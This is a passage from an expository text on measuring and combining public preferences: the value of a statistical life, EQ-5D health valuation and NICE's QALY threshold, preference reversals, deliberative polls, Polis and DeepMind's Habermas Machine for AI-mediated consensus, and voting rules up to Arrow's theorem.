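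### Inferring trade-offs from behaviour

Studying real choices avoids relying on hypothetical answers, and two kinds of choice have been especially useful. One is which job to take. Researchers collect data on pay, the risk of death in each job, and other things that affect pay, such as education and experience, then estimate how much extra employers pay for extra risk. If workers receive £300 a year more for an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, 10,000 such workers together receive £3 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average. Economists call the £3 million the value of a statistical life, and governments use such figures to decide how much to spend on safety.

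The inference works only if the workers know the risk and could have taken a safer job. A roofer who underestimates the danger, or who has no other offer, accepts less money than he otherwise would. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their wages are a poor guide to what everyone else would require. Poorer workers also accept less for the same risk, so estimates based on behaviour vary with income, as survey answers about willingness to pay do.

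The travel-cost method values places that charge little or nothing for entry. Suppose people in a nearby town spend £5 on each trip to a park and make 400 visits a year per 1,000 residents. In a town where the trip costs £10, the rate is 200 visits, and where it costs £15, nobody comes. If the towns are otherwise alike, the nearby residents would visit as often as the distant ones at the same cost. Plotting visits against cost gives a demand curve, and the area under it and above £5 is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 400 \times £10 = £2{,}000$ a year per 1,000 nearby residents. This is a benefit of about £5 per visit beyond what they spend.

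This estimate is too low if people who love the park have moved close to it, because their short trips understate how much they would pay. It also depends on how the researchers put a price on travel time and on trips with several stops. It omits the value that people who never visit place on the park's existence, which is why Alaska's lawyers needed a survey.

### Health valuation

Health services face trade-offs, such as whether to fund a drug that relieves pain or one that extends life, on which people's purchases rarely reveal their preferences. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on these decisions and relies on the public's answers to a standard set of questions. This is now one of the most developed uses of stated preferences in government.

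Patients first describe their health on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, they rate each of these five from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do the activity). This gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible health states, from 11111 to 55555. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, a "value set" then converts each state into a number on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead.

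Members of the public supply the values, on the grounds that they pay for the service and may one day need it. The choice of whom to ask matters because people who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. Using public values therefore means deciding whose preferences have authority before measuring any of them.

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, collected values for health states from 996 adults at randomly selected addresses in England. The main task was the time trade-off, in which a person compares ten years in a given health state with $t$ years in full health. The computer adjusts $t$ until the two lives seem about equally good to that person. The value of the state is then $t/10$, so if five healthy years seem as good as ten years in the state, its value is 0.5.

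Some people think a state is worse than being dead and would give up all ten years to avoid it. The software then adds ten years of full health to the start of both lives, so that these people have more years to trade. The value becomes $(t-10)/10$, so someone who would accept five healthy years in place of ten healthy years followed by ten in the state gives it a value of −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, when $t=0$.

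Nobody can value all 3,125 states this way. Each person valued ten states from a selection of 86, and also said which state was better in each of seven pairs. Devlin and colleagues then fitted a model to both sets of answers, in which each level of each problem subtracts a fixed amount from 1. With four levels of problem on each of five dimensions, there are 20 amounts to estimate. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) cites work that puts the minimum for this at about 1,000 respondents, because one interview gives so little information.

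For a patient in state 23245, with slight problems walking, moderate problems with self-care, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain and extreme anxiety or depression, the sum is

$$1 - (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247$$

The three decimal places suggest more precision than the answers had. Answers clustered at the round numbers 1, 0.5 and 0, and the share of states that respondents rated worse than dead varied with the interviewer. NICE chose not to use the English value set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Others still dispute those concerns. NICE kept using values from a 1993 survey for an older version of the questionnaire, which had three levels per dimension, and had analysts convert five-level answers to fit them.

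*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) presents a replacement based on 1,200 interviews in 2023 with a representative sample of UK adults, nearly all by video call. Each person valued ten of 102 states, and the worst state came out at −0.567. That is close to the −0.594 of the 1993 survey and much lower than the −0.285 that Devlin and colleagues found. NICE has adopted the new set, and analysts must use it in standard analyses for adults from 27 August 2026, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026). NICE said in April that it would not reopen past recommendations solely because of the new values.

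### From a value set to a funding decision

NICE multiplies these values by time. A year at 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and so does 0.7 of a year in full health. NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold. In April 2026 the government raised that threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. For severe conditions, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 before dividing.

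Respondents trade years of life instead of pounds, so a rich person's preferences don't count for more just because money matters less to them. This avoids the worst problem with willingness to pay, though years of life aren't a perfectly neutral measure, since people differ in how they feel about death and about a shorter life.

Small changes in the values can have a large effect on funding. A hypothetical migraine drug that costs £5,000 a year and raises a patient's health from 0.50 to 0.70 gains 0.20 QALYs a year, at £25,000 each. If a new value set puts the same two states at 0.65 and 0.775, the gain falls to 0.125 QALYs and the cost per QALY rises to £40,000, which is above the threshold, even though the drug works as well as before. For a cancer drug that gives patients one more year in the first state, the cost per QALY falls, because that year now counts as 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.50.

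These numbers are invented, but the effect is about the right size. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran the models behind 39 NICE decisions with the new UK values. They converted the original health values and left everything else unchanged.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | 12% lower |
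| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | Mixed (lower in 7, higher in 4) |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 11 | 59% higher |

The last group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. The new set gives most health states higher values within a narrower range, so improving someone's health counts for less and keeping them alive counts for more. This is partly because the 1993 model subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on any dimension, which applied to 211 of the 243 states in the older questionnaire. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry's trade association that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an interest in saying so, but NICE's own assessment shows an effect in the same direction.

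In the new values, anxiety and usual activities carry more relative weight than they did in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care carry less. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, points out that the questionnaire and the interview method also changed. Some of the difference may come from those changes, and nobody can fully separate their effect from a real change in British people's preferences.

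There is also no outside standard for judging which set is right, as Cheng and colleagues note. They scored the same 7,169 people in England with the two five-level sets and got nearly identical averages, 0.891 with the UK values and 0.885 with the earlier English ones. But among people who called their health very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313. The two sets give the closest results for people who are fairly well and different results for the very ill, whose treatment depends most on these values.

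The preferences people state also depend on the type of question. A time trade-off asks people about their own life, and the new value set tends to favour drugs that extend life. When researchers instead ask how the health service should spend its money on patients near the end of life, many respondents would put better quality of life ahead of more time, according to OHE. People can consistently want one thing for themselves and another for a shared budget, so a health service that follows "what the public wants" has to decide which of these preferences to use.

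### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a sharper inconsistency in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, often asked more for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

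This is a preference reversal. The two methods should give the same ranking, since anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much money for it as for the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. In work published in 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that weak incentives or confusion caused the reversals. They ruled out several explanations, but the reversals persisted.

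The main cause seems to be that people overprice the long shot. When asked for a price in dollars, they start from the $16 prize and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds, whereas when asked to choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one when asked, using whatever the task makes prominent. This goes further than the survey researchers' point about unsettled opinions, because here people understand both bets and have money at stake.

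Constructed preferences can look deceptively orderly. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked MBA students to write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods, and then state the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the item. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. A choice experiment could likewise yield sensible-looking coefficients whose overall level came from the range of fares the researchers happened to show.

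But when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated this kind of experiment in 2012, they found much weaker effects. Plott himself came to think that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. In one experiment that supports this view, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with participants so that they lost money each time they reversed their preferences, and most soon stopped doing so. People can get this kind of practice when buying groceries, but not when choosing between ten years of severe pain and five healthy ones, so constructed answers are a bigger danger in the cases where governments have to rely on surveys.

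### Correcting choices for mistakes

If the way a question is asked changes people's answers, a policymaker could try to remove the errors and follow the preferences that remain. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised this idea, arguing that governments and employers should arrange choices so that people do better by their own standards. They counted a decision as poor if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and full self-control. This test is close to how full-information theories define an idealised preference, although Thaler and Sunstein used it for modest purposes, such as enrolling workers in a pension by default and letting them opt out.

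Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious procedure in 2009. It starts with all the choices a person makes under different framings, such as different defaults or orders of presentation. An option $x$ counts as better for the person than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the framing. If the framing changes which one the person chooses, the procedure doesn't rank them.

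Suppose the council's residents value saving an hour of travel at £9 when the survey lists the fare first and at £14 when it lists the journey time first. A new route that saves ten minutes for an extra £1 costs £6 per hour saved, so it is worth having on either figure. At an extra £3, it costs £18 per hour and isn't worth having on either. At an extra £2, or £12 per hour, the council can't tell whether the route is worth having. Reporting the range is honest but less convenient than giving a single number, and it still settles two of the three cases.

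Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the range by discarding choices people made while misunderstanding their situation. For example, if an American in London looks left and steps in front of a bus, that doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Researchers can use evidence about attention and memory to identify such mistakes without a theory of what the pedestrian really wanted.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden named this approach "preference purification" and criticised it in 2016. In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the shell's errors reveals consistent preferences. They doubt that any such agent exists. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with full information, perfect reasoning and as much self-control as he likes, he may still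 find the item in front more tempting, because logic doesn't determine how much he should want cake. In that case, he has made no error of fact or reasoning to correct, and he has no hidden preference about cake to uncover.

In defence of his method, Bernheim argues that it never needed an inner agent, since it corrects only misunderstandings of the options and treats any remaining inconsistency as genuine ambiguity. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also argues that economists can correct choices without believing in such an agent. Sunstein thinks many cases are easy because people plainly wanted something before anyone intervened, as when a driver follows a satnav to a destination she chose herself. But he concedes that where people had no earlier preference, or the intervention creates one, asking what they would judge better may give no single answer.

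I think the objection is decisive against anyone who assumes that a complete, consistent ranking must exist, but weak against those who only want to correct factual mistakes.

Health researchers do both. Devlin and colleagues dropped 84 of their 996 respondents for giving all ten states the same value or for rating the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw. Those people had very probably misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. But the team also assumed that 150 people who had given several states a value of exactly 0 were reluctant to use negative numbers, and treated them as if they might have meant something lower, though some may have meant 0.

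Rowen and colleagues left more of this judgement to the respondents by letting them mark any answers they would reconsider, and excluded those answers from the model. With this method, researchers don't have to guess what a more rational version of a respondent would have said, though respondents can still miss a mistake or have second thoughts about an answer that was right the first time.

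## Letting people learn and deliberate before they are asked

The methods described so far mostly record what people want given what they know when asked. In the second stage of the stepwise method, the council informs a group of residents before asking them again, so it records their informed preferences. Supporters often claim that the result also shows what the whole public would think if informed. This hypothetical opinion is closer to an idealised preference, because most of the public never took part.

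### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which begins like an ordinary survey, with a random sample and a questionnaire. The organisers then send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, vetted by advisers who disagree with one another. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and split at random into small groups. Each group has a moderator trained to hide their own opinions. The groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions for panels of opposing experts. At the end, everyone privately answers the same questionnaire again. They never vote as a group or write a joint recommendation, so nobody has to side with the majority in public.

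In September 2019, 526 American registered voters did this at a hotel in Dallas, in an event called America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with a control group of 844 voters who answered the same questions but had no briefing or discussion. The participants considered 47 proposals, of which 26 had sharply divided the parties in the first survey. Opinion on some of these changed a great deal:

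| Proposal | Supporters among | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

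On 20 of the 26 divisive proposals, the gap between the parties' average positions narrowed significantly compared with the control group. Some narrowing was likely by chance, because the researchers had picked these proposals for their wide gaps in the first survey. But chance would have narrowed the gaps in the control group too, and that group's answers barely changed.

The parties sometimes moved closer together by shifting in the same direction. As Republicans turned against admitting fewer refugees, Democratic opposition to the idea also rose, from 58% to 75%. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals. Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party also rose, from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' average rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35.

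Fishkin and colleagues report that people given only the information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all, so the briefing papers alone probably don't explain these changes. They think discussion helps because people who expect to justify their views try harder to be accurate, and because many partisans have never seriously considered the other side's arguments. If so, the council can't get the same effect by posting the bus accounts to every household. The result also depends on a discussion among about a dozen people in a room, not just on the facts.

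### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly chosen people, but it asks them to agree on a recommendation. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia set one up to decide whether to change its voting system. It had about 160 members, with one man and one woman drawn by lot from each electoral district and two Indigenous members. They spent a series of weekends learning about voting systems from academics and held public hearings around the province. They then met again and voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates.

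The main record of an assembly is its recommendation and the reasons for it, whereas a deliberative poll records how each person's answers changed. An assembly's members have to turn their opinions into a proposal that could work, which a questionnaire doesn't require. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a lopsided vote reflects private conviction or a wish to end in agreement. Citizens' juries work similarly, with up to about two dozen people.

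### Polis

These events are expensive, and at most a few hundred people can take part. Fishkin describes this as a trilemma between including many people, giving them equal influence and having them think carefully. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a mass vote gives many people equal influence but doesn't get them to think carefully, while a deliberative poll achieves equal influence and careful thought only within a small group. Software might ease this trade-off.

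Polis is a website where participants write short statements about an issue and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to a statement, which discourages quarrels, but they can write a new one. The organisers usually supply a few statements to start with and little other information.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.

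A method called k-means then sorts the people on the map into groups. It picks a trial centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until people stop changing groups. The software tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

To find statements that appeal across the groups, Polis scores each statement by multiplying together its level of agreement in every group. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agree with the statement out of $V_g$ who voted on it, the score is

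$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement from scoring 100% in a group because a single person has seen it and agreed.

Suppose 200 of the council's participants fall into a group of bus riders and 100 into a group of drivers. "Run the last bus at midnight" is supported by 180 riders and 20 drivers, and "Show live arrival times at every stop" by 140 riders and 60 drivers. Each has 200 supporters out of 300. But the midnight bus scores $0.90 \times 0.21 \approx 0.18$, while the live arrival times score $0.70 \times 0.60 \approx 0.42$. Because the score multiplies the two groups' figures, strong support in one group can't fully make up for weak support in another, however large the first group is.

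The scoring favours statements that few people mind, so "buses should be safe" would score higher than both. The scores also depend on who takes part, and people who follow a link are rarely a random sample. Tessler and colleagues add that tools like Polis make little use of the content of what people write and may miss the reasoning behind their votes. People may well learn something from reading other people's statements, but unless the organisers add information and measure opinion again, Polis mainly maps current preferences.

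### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write a statement that a whole group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

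Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. The participants then rank several of the resulting statements themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision. The session takes about 15 minutes, and the researchers record people's positions before and after it.

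In one trial, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and promised them a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for their greater length. The margin was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and the test left out the revision stage. In other trials, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

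The sessions also changed people's positions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, the same as if one group in five had moved from three to two to four to one. It didn't rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But those people never talked to each other, so this result doesn't show that the machine works better than ordinary discussion. Agreement rose by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that the increase comes from a well-written compromise, whoever writes it.

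Minority opinions had almost exactly their proportionate weight, 29%, in the first drafts and 36% in the revisions, so the system was not ignoring dissenters in its search for agreement. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then ran a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions had no experts or fact-finding stage, so participants reflected on other people's opinions without becoming much better informed about prisons. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group that began with a false belief could have ended with a well-drafted statement of it.

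Researchers have since questioned both the aim and the evidence. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to steer deliberation towards consensus, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a group statement can set out a disagreement fairly. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worried that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it more objective than it is, without realising how much depends on choices such as the ranking method (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, 2025).

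Other AI systems have had mixed results. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise 3,000 written opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority views. The models wrote their summaries without the predicted rankings and rounds of criticism that the Habermas Machine uses, so the finding counts more against simpler systems than against the 2024 result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. They were about as satisfied, and felt about as well heard, with an AI facilitator as without one.

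*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested having an AI guide people's reflection before they talked to each other. During discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 in two comparison conditions. Opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which slightly eases the concern that the AI steered people's views.

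Simulating the participants as well is less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The AI agents, built from real people's survey records, matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each agent reason alone.

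### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Deliberation can help a group decide even if its members don't come to want the same thing, which people often expect to happen with enough information and time. Suppose a town is choosing between coal, gas and wind power. A third of residents rank them coal, gas, wind; a third rank them gas, wind, coal; and a third rank them wind, coal, gas. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal, so whichever option the council picks, a majority would rather have another.

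With an odd number of voters, this can't happen if everyone places the options on the same line and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Someone who cares most about cost ranks coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares most about clean air ranks wind, gas, coal. Only people who put gas last break the pattern. Economists call preferences that fit it single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the favourite of the voter in the middle of the line beats every other option in a pairwise vote. The seven guests choosing juice had single-peaked preferences, with apple between orange and grape, which is why apple won its pairwise votes.

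List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation moves people towards this pattern. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the British monarchy. For each issue they found the ordering of the options that fitted the most people, and calculated

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

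where $m$ is the number of people whose preferences are single-peaked on that ordering and $n$ is the number in the sample. The average rose from about 0.51 before deliberation to 0.61 after it. On the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, the average gain was 0.134. On the three that people had already argued about a great deal, $S$ didn't rise at all (the average change was −0.006).

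Learning seems to explain part of the gain. Single-peakedness rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend, against 0.052 among those who knew less. The paper treats this as evidence that people weren't merely copying politicians' rankings.

But agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell slightly. Understanding a choice better can move people in opposite directions. One resident may support the late bus until she learns that the council would pay for it by cutting the morning route to her daughter's school. Another may oppose it until he hears that hospital cleaners walk home at midnight. Facts can settle a dispute about what a policy will do, but they can also show people who have different interests, or who weigh cost and fairness differently, that they disagree more than they thought.

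In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012), Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argue that agreeing on the line is harder than it looks for a group with diverse values, because its members must agree both on which consideration matters and on where each option falls. A resident who opposes wind turbines because they spoil the hills may understand cost and pollution well but judge the options by something else. If discussion moved her onto the common line, her reason for objecting would be lost.

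Deliberation also affects which option wins. On eight of the 13 issues, the option that beat all the others in pairwise votes changed over the weekend. A council that surveyed residents without informing them first would often have chosen a different option.

### Would an informed public think the same?

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define people's "full-consideration" attitudes as those they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. A weekend of deliberation provides far less of both, so it is more realistic to claim that it moves people towards those attitudes and that other members of the public would move the same way.

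One problem is that participants choose to take part, which makes it harder to say how other people's opinions would have changed. For America in One Room, 2,741 people in the group eligible to attend answered the first survey and 526 went to Dallas, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Weighting can correct for differences in age or party, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing policy with strangers. Self-selection can't easily explain the changes among those who attended, though, since people willing to travel were unlikely to drop their views on refugees that month without the event.

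The organisers also influence the result by choosing the topics, the experts and the options. More than 90% of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is good evidence about the moderators but weak evidence about the briefing, because people who learned about a subject from a document are badly placed to notice what it left out. Advisers from both parties can catch a slanted argument, but they are less likely to notice that the briefing omits an argument neither party makes.

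Whoever writes a first draft may have lasting influence too. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, model a process in which randomly chosen pairs of people revise a policy, represented as a point between 0 and 1. If the current draft is $O_{t-1}$ and the two people's ideal policies are $U$ and $V$, the next draft is

$$O_t = (1-\lambda)\,\text{median}(U, V, O_{t-1}) + \lambda O_{t-1}$$

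Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the existing draft anchors them. Suppose the draft is at 0.2 and the two people want 0.6 and 0.8. They move it to 0.6 if $\lambda$ is 0, but only to 0.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. Over many rounds, the first draft's influence fades, and strong anchoring makes the eventual result steadier. A real assembly has only a few rounds, so the first draft could still strongly affect the final one.

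Discussion may distort opinion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups tend to become more extreme in the direction they already lean, because members hear more arguments for that side and want to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls use balanced materials to counter the first cause and private questionnaires to counter the second. The evidence mostly supports their reply. Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become uniform, grow more extreme or follow their socially advantaged members. This finding applies to carefully designed events, and a public meeting in the council chamber has few of the same protections.

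*Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out that the usual measures, a group's average opinion and its spread, can't show how its members converged. Suppose two people rate the late bus at 2 out of 10 and two rate it at 8, and afterwards two rate it at 4 and two at 6. Everyone may have edged towards the middle, or the two sides may have crossed over, with the 2s moving to 6 and the 8s to 4. The average and spread are the same in both cases, but the second would mean that the arguments had changed minds much more deeply.

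The changes in policy opinion don't seem to last, either. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later, using a single left-to-right score based on the 26 divisive proposals. The participants had moved a long way back towards their original views, and the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group.

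The paper argues that this doesn't defeat the purpose of consulting people, because the public wants advice from those who have just heard the arguments, and memories fade once participants return to their usual news and friends. That is a fair defence of using the result as advice, just as a court doesn't ask jurors to remember the evidence a year later. It is a weaker defence of the larger claim that the result shows what participants really thought underneath, or what the public would settle on if informed. That claim is hard to support if participants no longer hold the view themselves.

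Voting intentions did still differ a year after the event, with Joe Biden leading Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement among those who had deliberated. Since attendance was voluntary, some of it may instead reflect who chose to attend.

The best evidence for the larger claim would come from repeating an event with different people, organisers and briefings to see whether opinion moved the same way. The Habermas Machine assembly did part of this. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence of a common shift on five, but all the groups used the same machine and format. For now, the council can fairly say that its participants changed their minds after hearing both sides, but not that the rest of the city would.

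### Participants and everyone else

The more a deliberative event changes its participants, the less they resemble the public they were chosen to represent. Of the British Columbia assembly members who voted, 95% supported the new voting system, compared with 58% of voters in the province's 2005 referendum. Unlike most voters, the members had spent most of a year on the question. Some residents will see a recommendation like this as what they would have chosen with more time, and others will see it as the opinion of 160 people they never elected.

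Supporters of deliberation want to close this gap by involving many more people. Fishkin and colleagues suggest video discussions with an automated moderator, which avoid the cost of flights and hotels. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast an AI mediator works. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save them time but leave them no better informed.

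The public seems to have little appetite for handing over that much. In one round of its Global Dialogues survey, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 38% of respondents wanted AI to help find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would use that common ground as the basis for new policy. By contrast, 77% thought they would be more likely to get involved if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a local decision would mean for their household. The respondents were mostly young and online, and people who say they would take part often don't.

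The council could more cheaply send a new sample of residents the reasons participants gave for changing their minds, then ask them about the late bus. If support rose among these residents too, the council would have more reason to treat the weekend's result as a guide to opinion across the city. But the earlier finding that information alone changes few opinions suggests that much of the gap between participants and other residents would remain.

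## Combining individual preferences into one result

The council now has answers from a survey, a choice experiment or a weekend of discussion, and it needs to combine them into one ranking. Every rule for doing this requires a list of the people whose preferences count, so the council first has to decide who is on that list.

### Who is counted

The obvious preferences to combine are those of the city's adult residents, but the buses also carry commuters from outside the boundary and children too young to vote. A new tramway would serve people not yet born, and if it crossed a marsh, it would affect the animals living there.

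One popular principle is to count everyone whose interests the decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can tell who is affected until they know which options are open, which depends on who decides. He concluded that the principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. The council can't settle whether commuters count by holding a vote, because the vote needs a list of voters that already includes or excludes them. Political theorists call the problem of deciding who counts the boundary problem. Formal theories of aggregation assume it has already been settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's question arises only once somebody has fixed the people and the options.

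People and animals whose preferences aren't counted can still matter, but only as far as those who are counted care about them. That may be enough to protect children with devoted parents, but it protects caged hens much less. Yudkowsky's CEV works this way, since it would extrapolate the wishes of living humans and give animals whatever weight those wishes gave them.

Including someone who can't answer questions requires a substitute for their answers. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to use for their children. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy while playing the part of people living in 2060. Biologists have measured how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, which reveals the hen's own preference. The Yahaba residents had to guess what people who don't exist would want, and this carries the same risks as any idealised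 preference.

### Four rules and three winners

Suppose nine voters rank three options. Option A keeps the present timetable, B adds one late bus and C runs buses all night. Four voters rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices | **A** wins with 4, against 3 for C and 2 for B |
| Pairwise majority | Compares the options two at a time | **B** beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 |
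| Borda count | Gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second | **B** wins with 11, against 8 each for A and C |
| Instant run-off | Drops the option with fewest first choices and transfers its votes | B drops out, then **C** beats A by 5 to 4 |

Plurality counts only first choices, so its result doesn't reflect that a majority ranks A last. Instant run-off uses second choices, but only those of voters whose favourite has been eliminated. Here it eliminates the one option that would have beaten either of the others head-to-head.

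Suppose the two voters who put B first are commuters, and the council removes them from the voter list because they live outside the city. Option A then has four of the seven remaining first choices and wins under all four rules. Here, the choice of who can vote affects the result more than the choice between any two of the rules that had picked B or C.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules could turn people's rankings into a collective ranking while meeting five conditions:

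- The rule gives a result whatever rankings people happen to have.
- The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

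He proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five, so every practical method gives up at least one.

Pairwise majority voting gives up the second condition. It can produce a cycle, as it did with coal, gas and wind, and then whoever sets the order of votes can often choose the winner. Majority votes on logically linked questions can also contradict each other, which matters for merging people's beliefs. The nine voters avoid a cycle because their preferences are single-peaked along the line from A to C. A council that knew that preferences would always be single-peaked could keep majority rule and give up the first condition instead.

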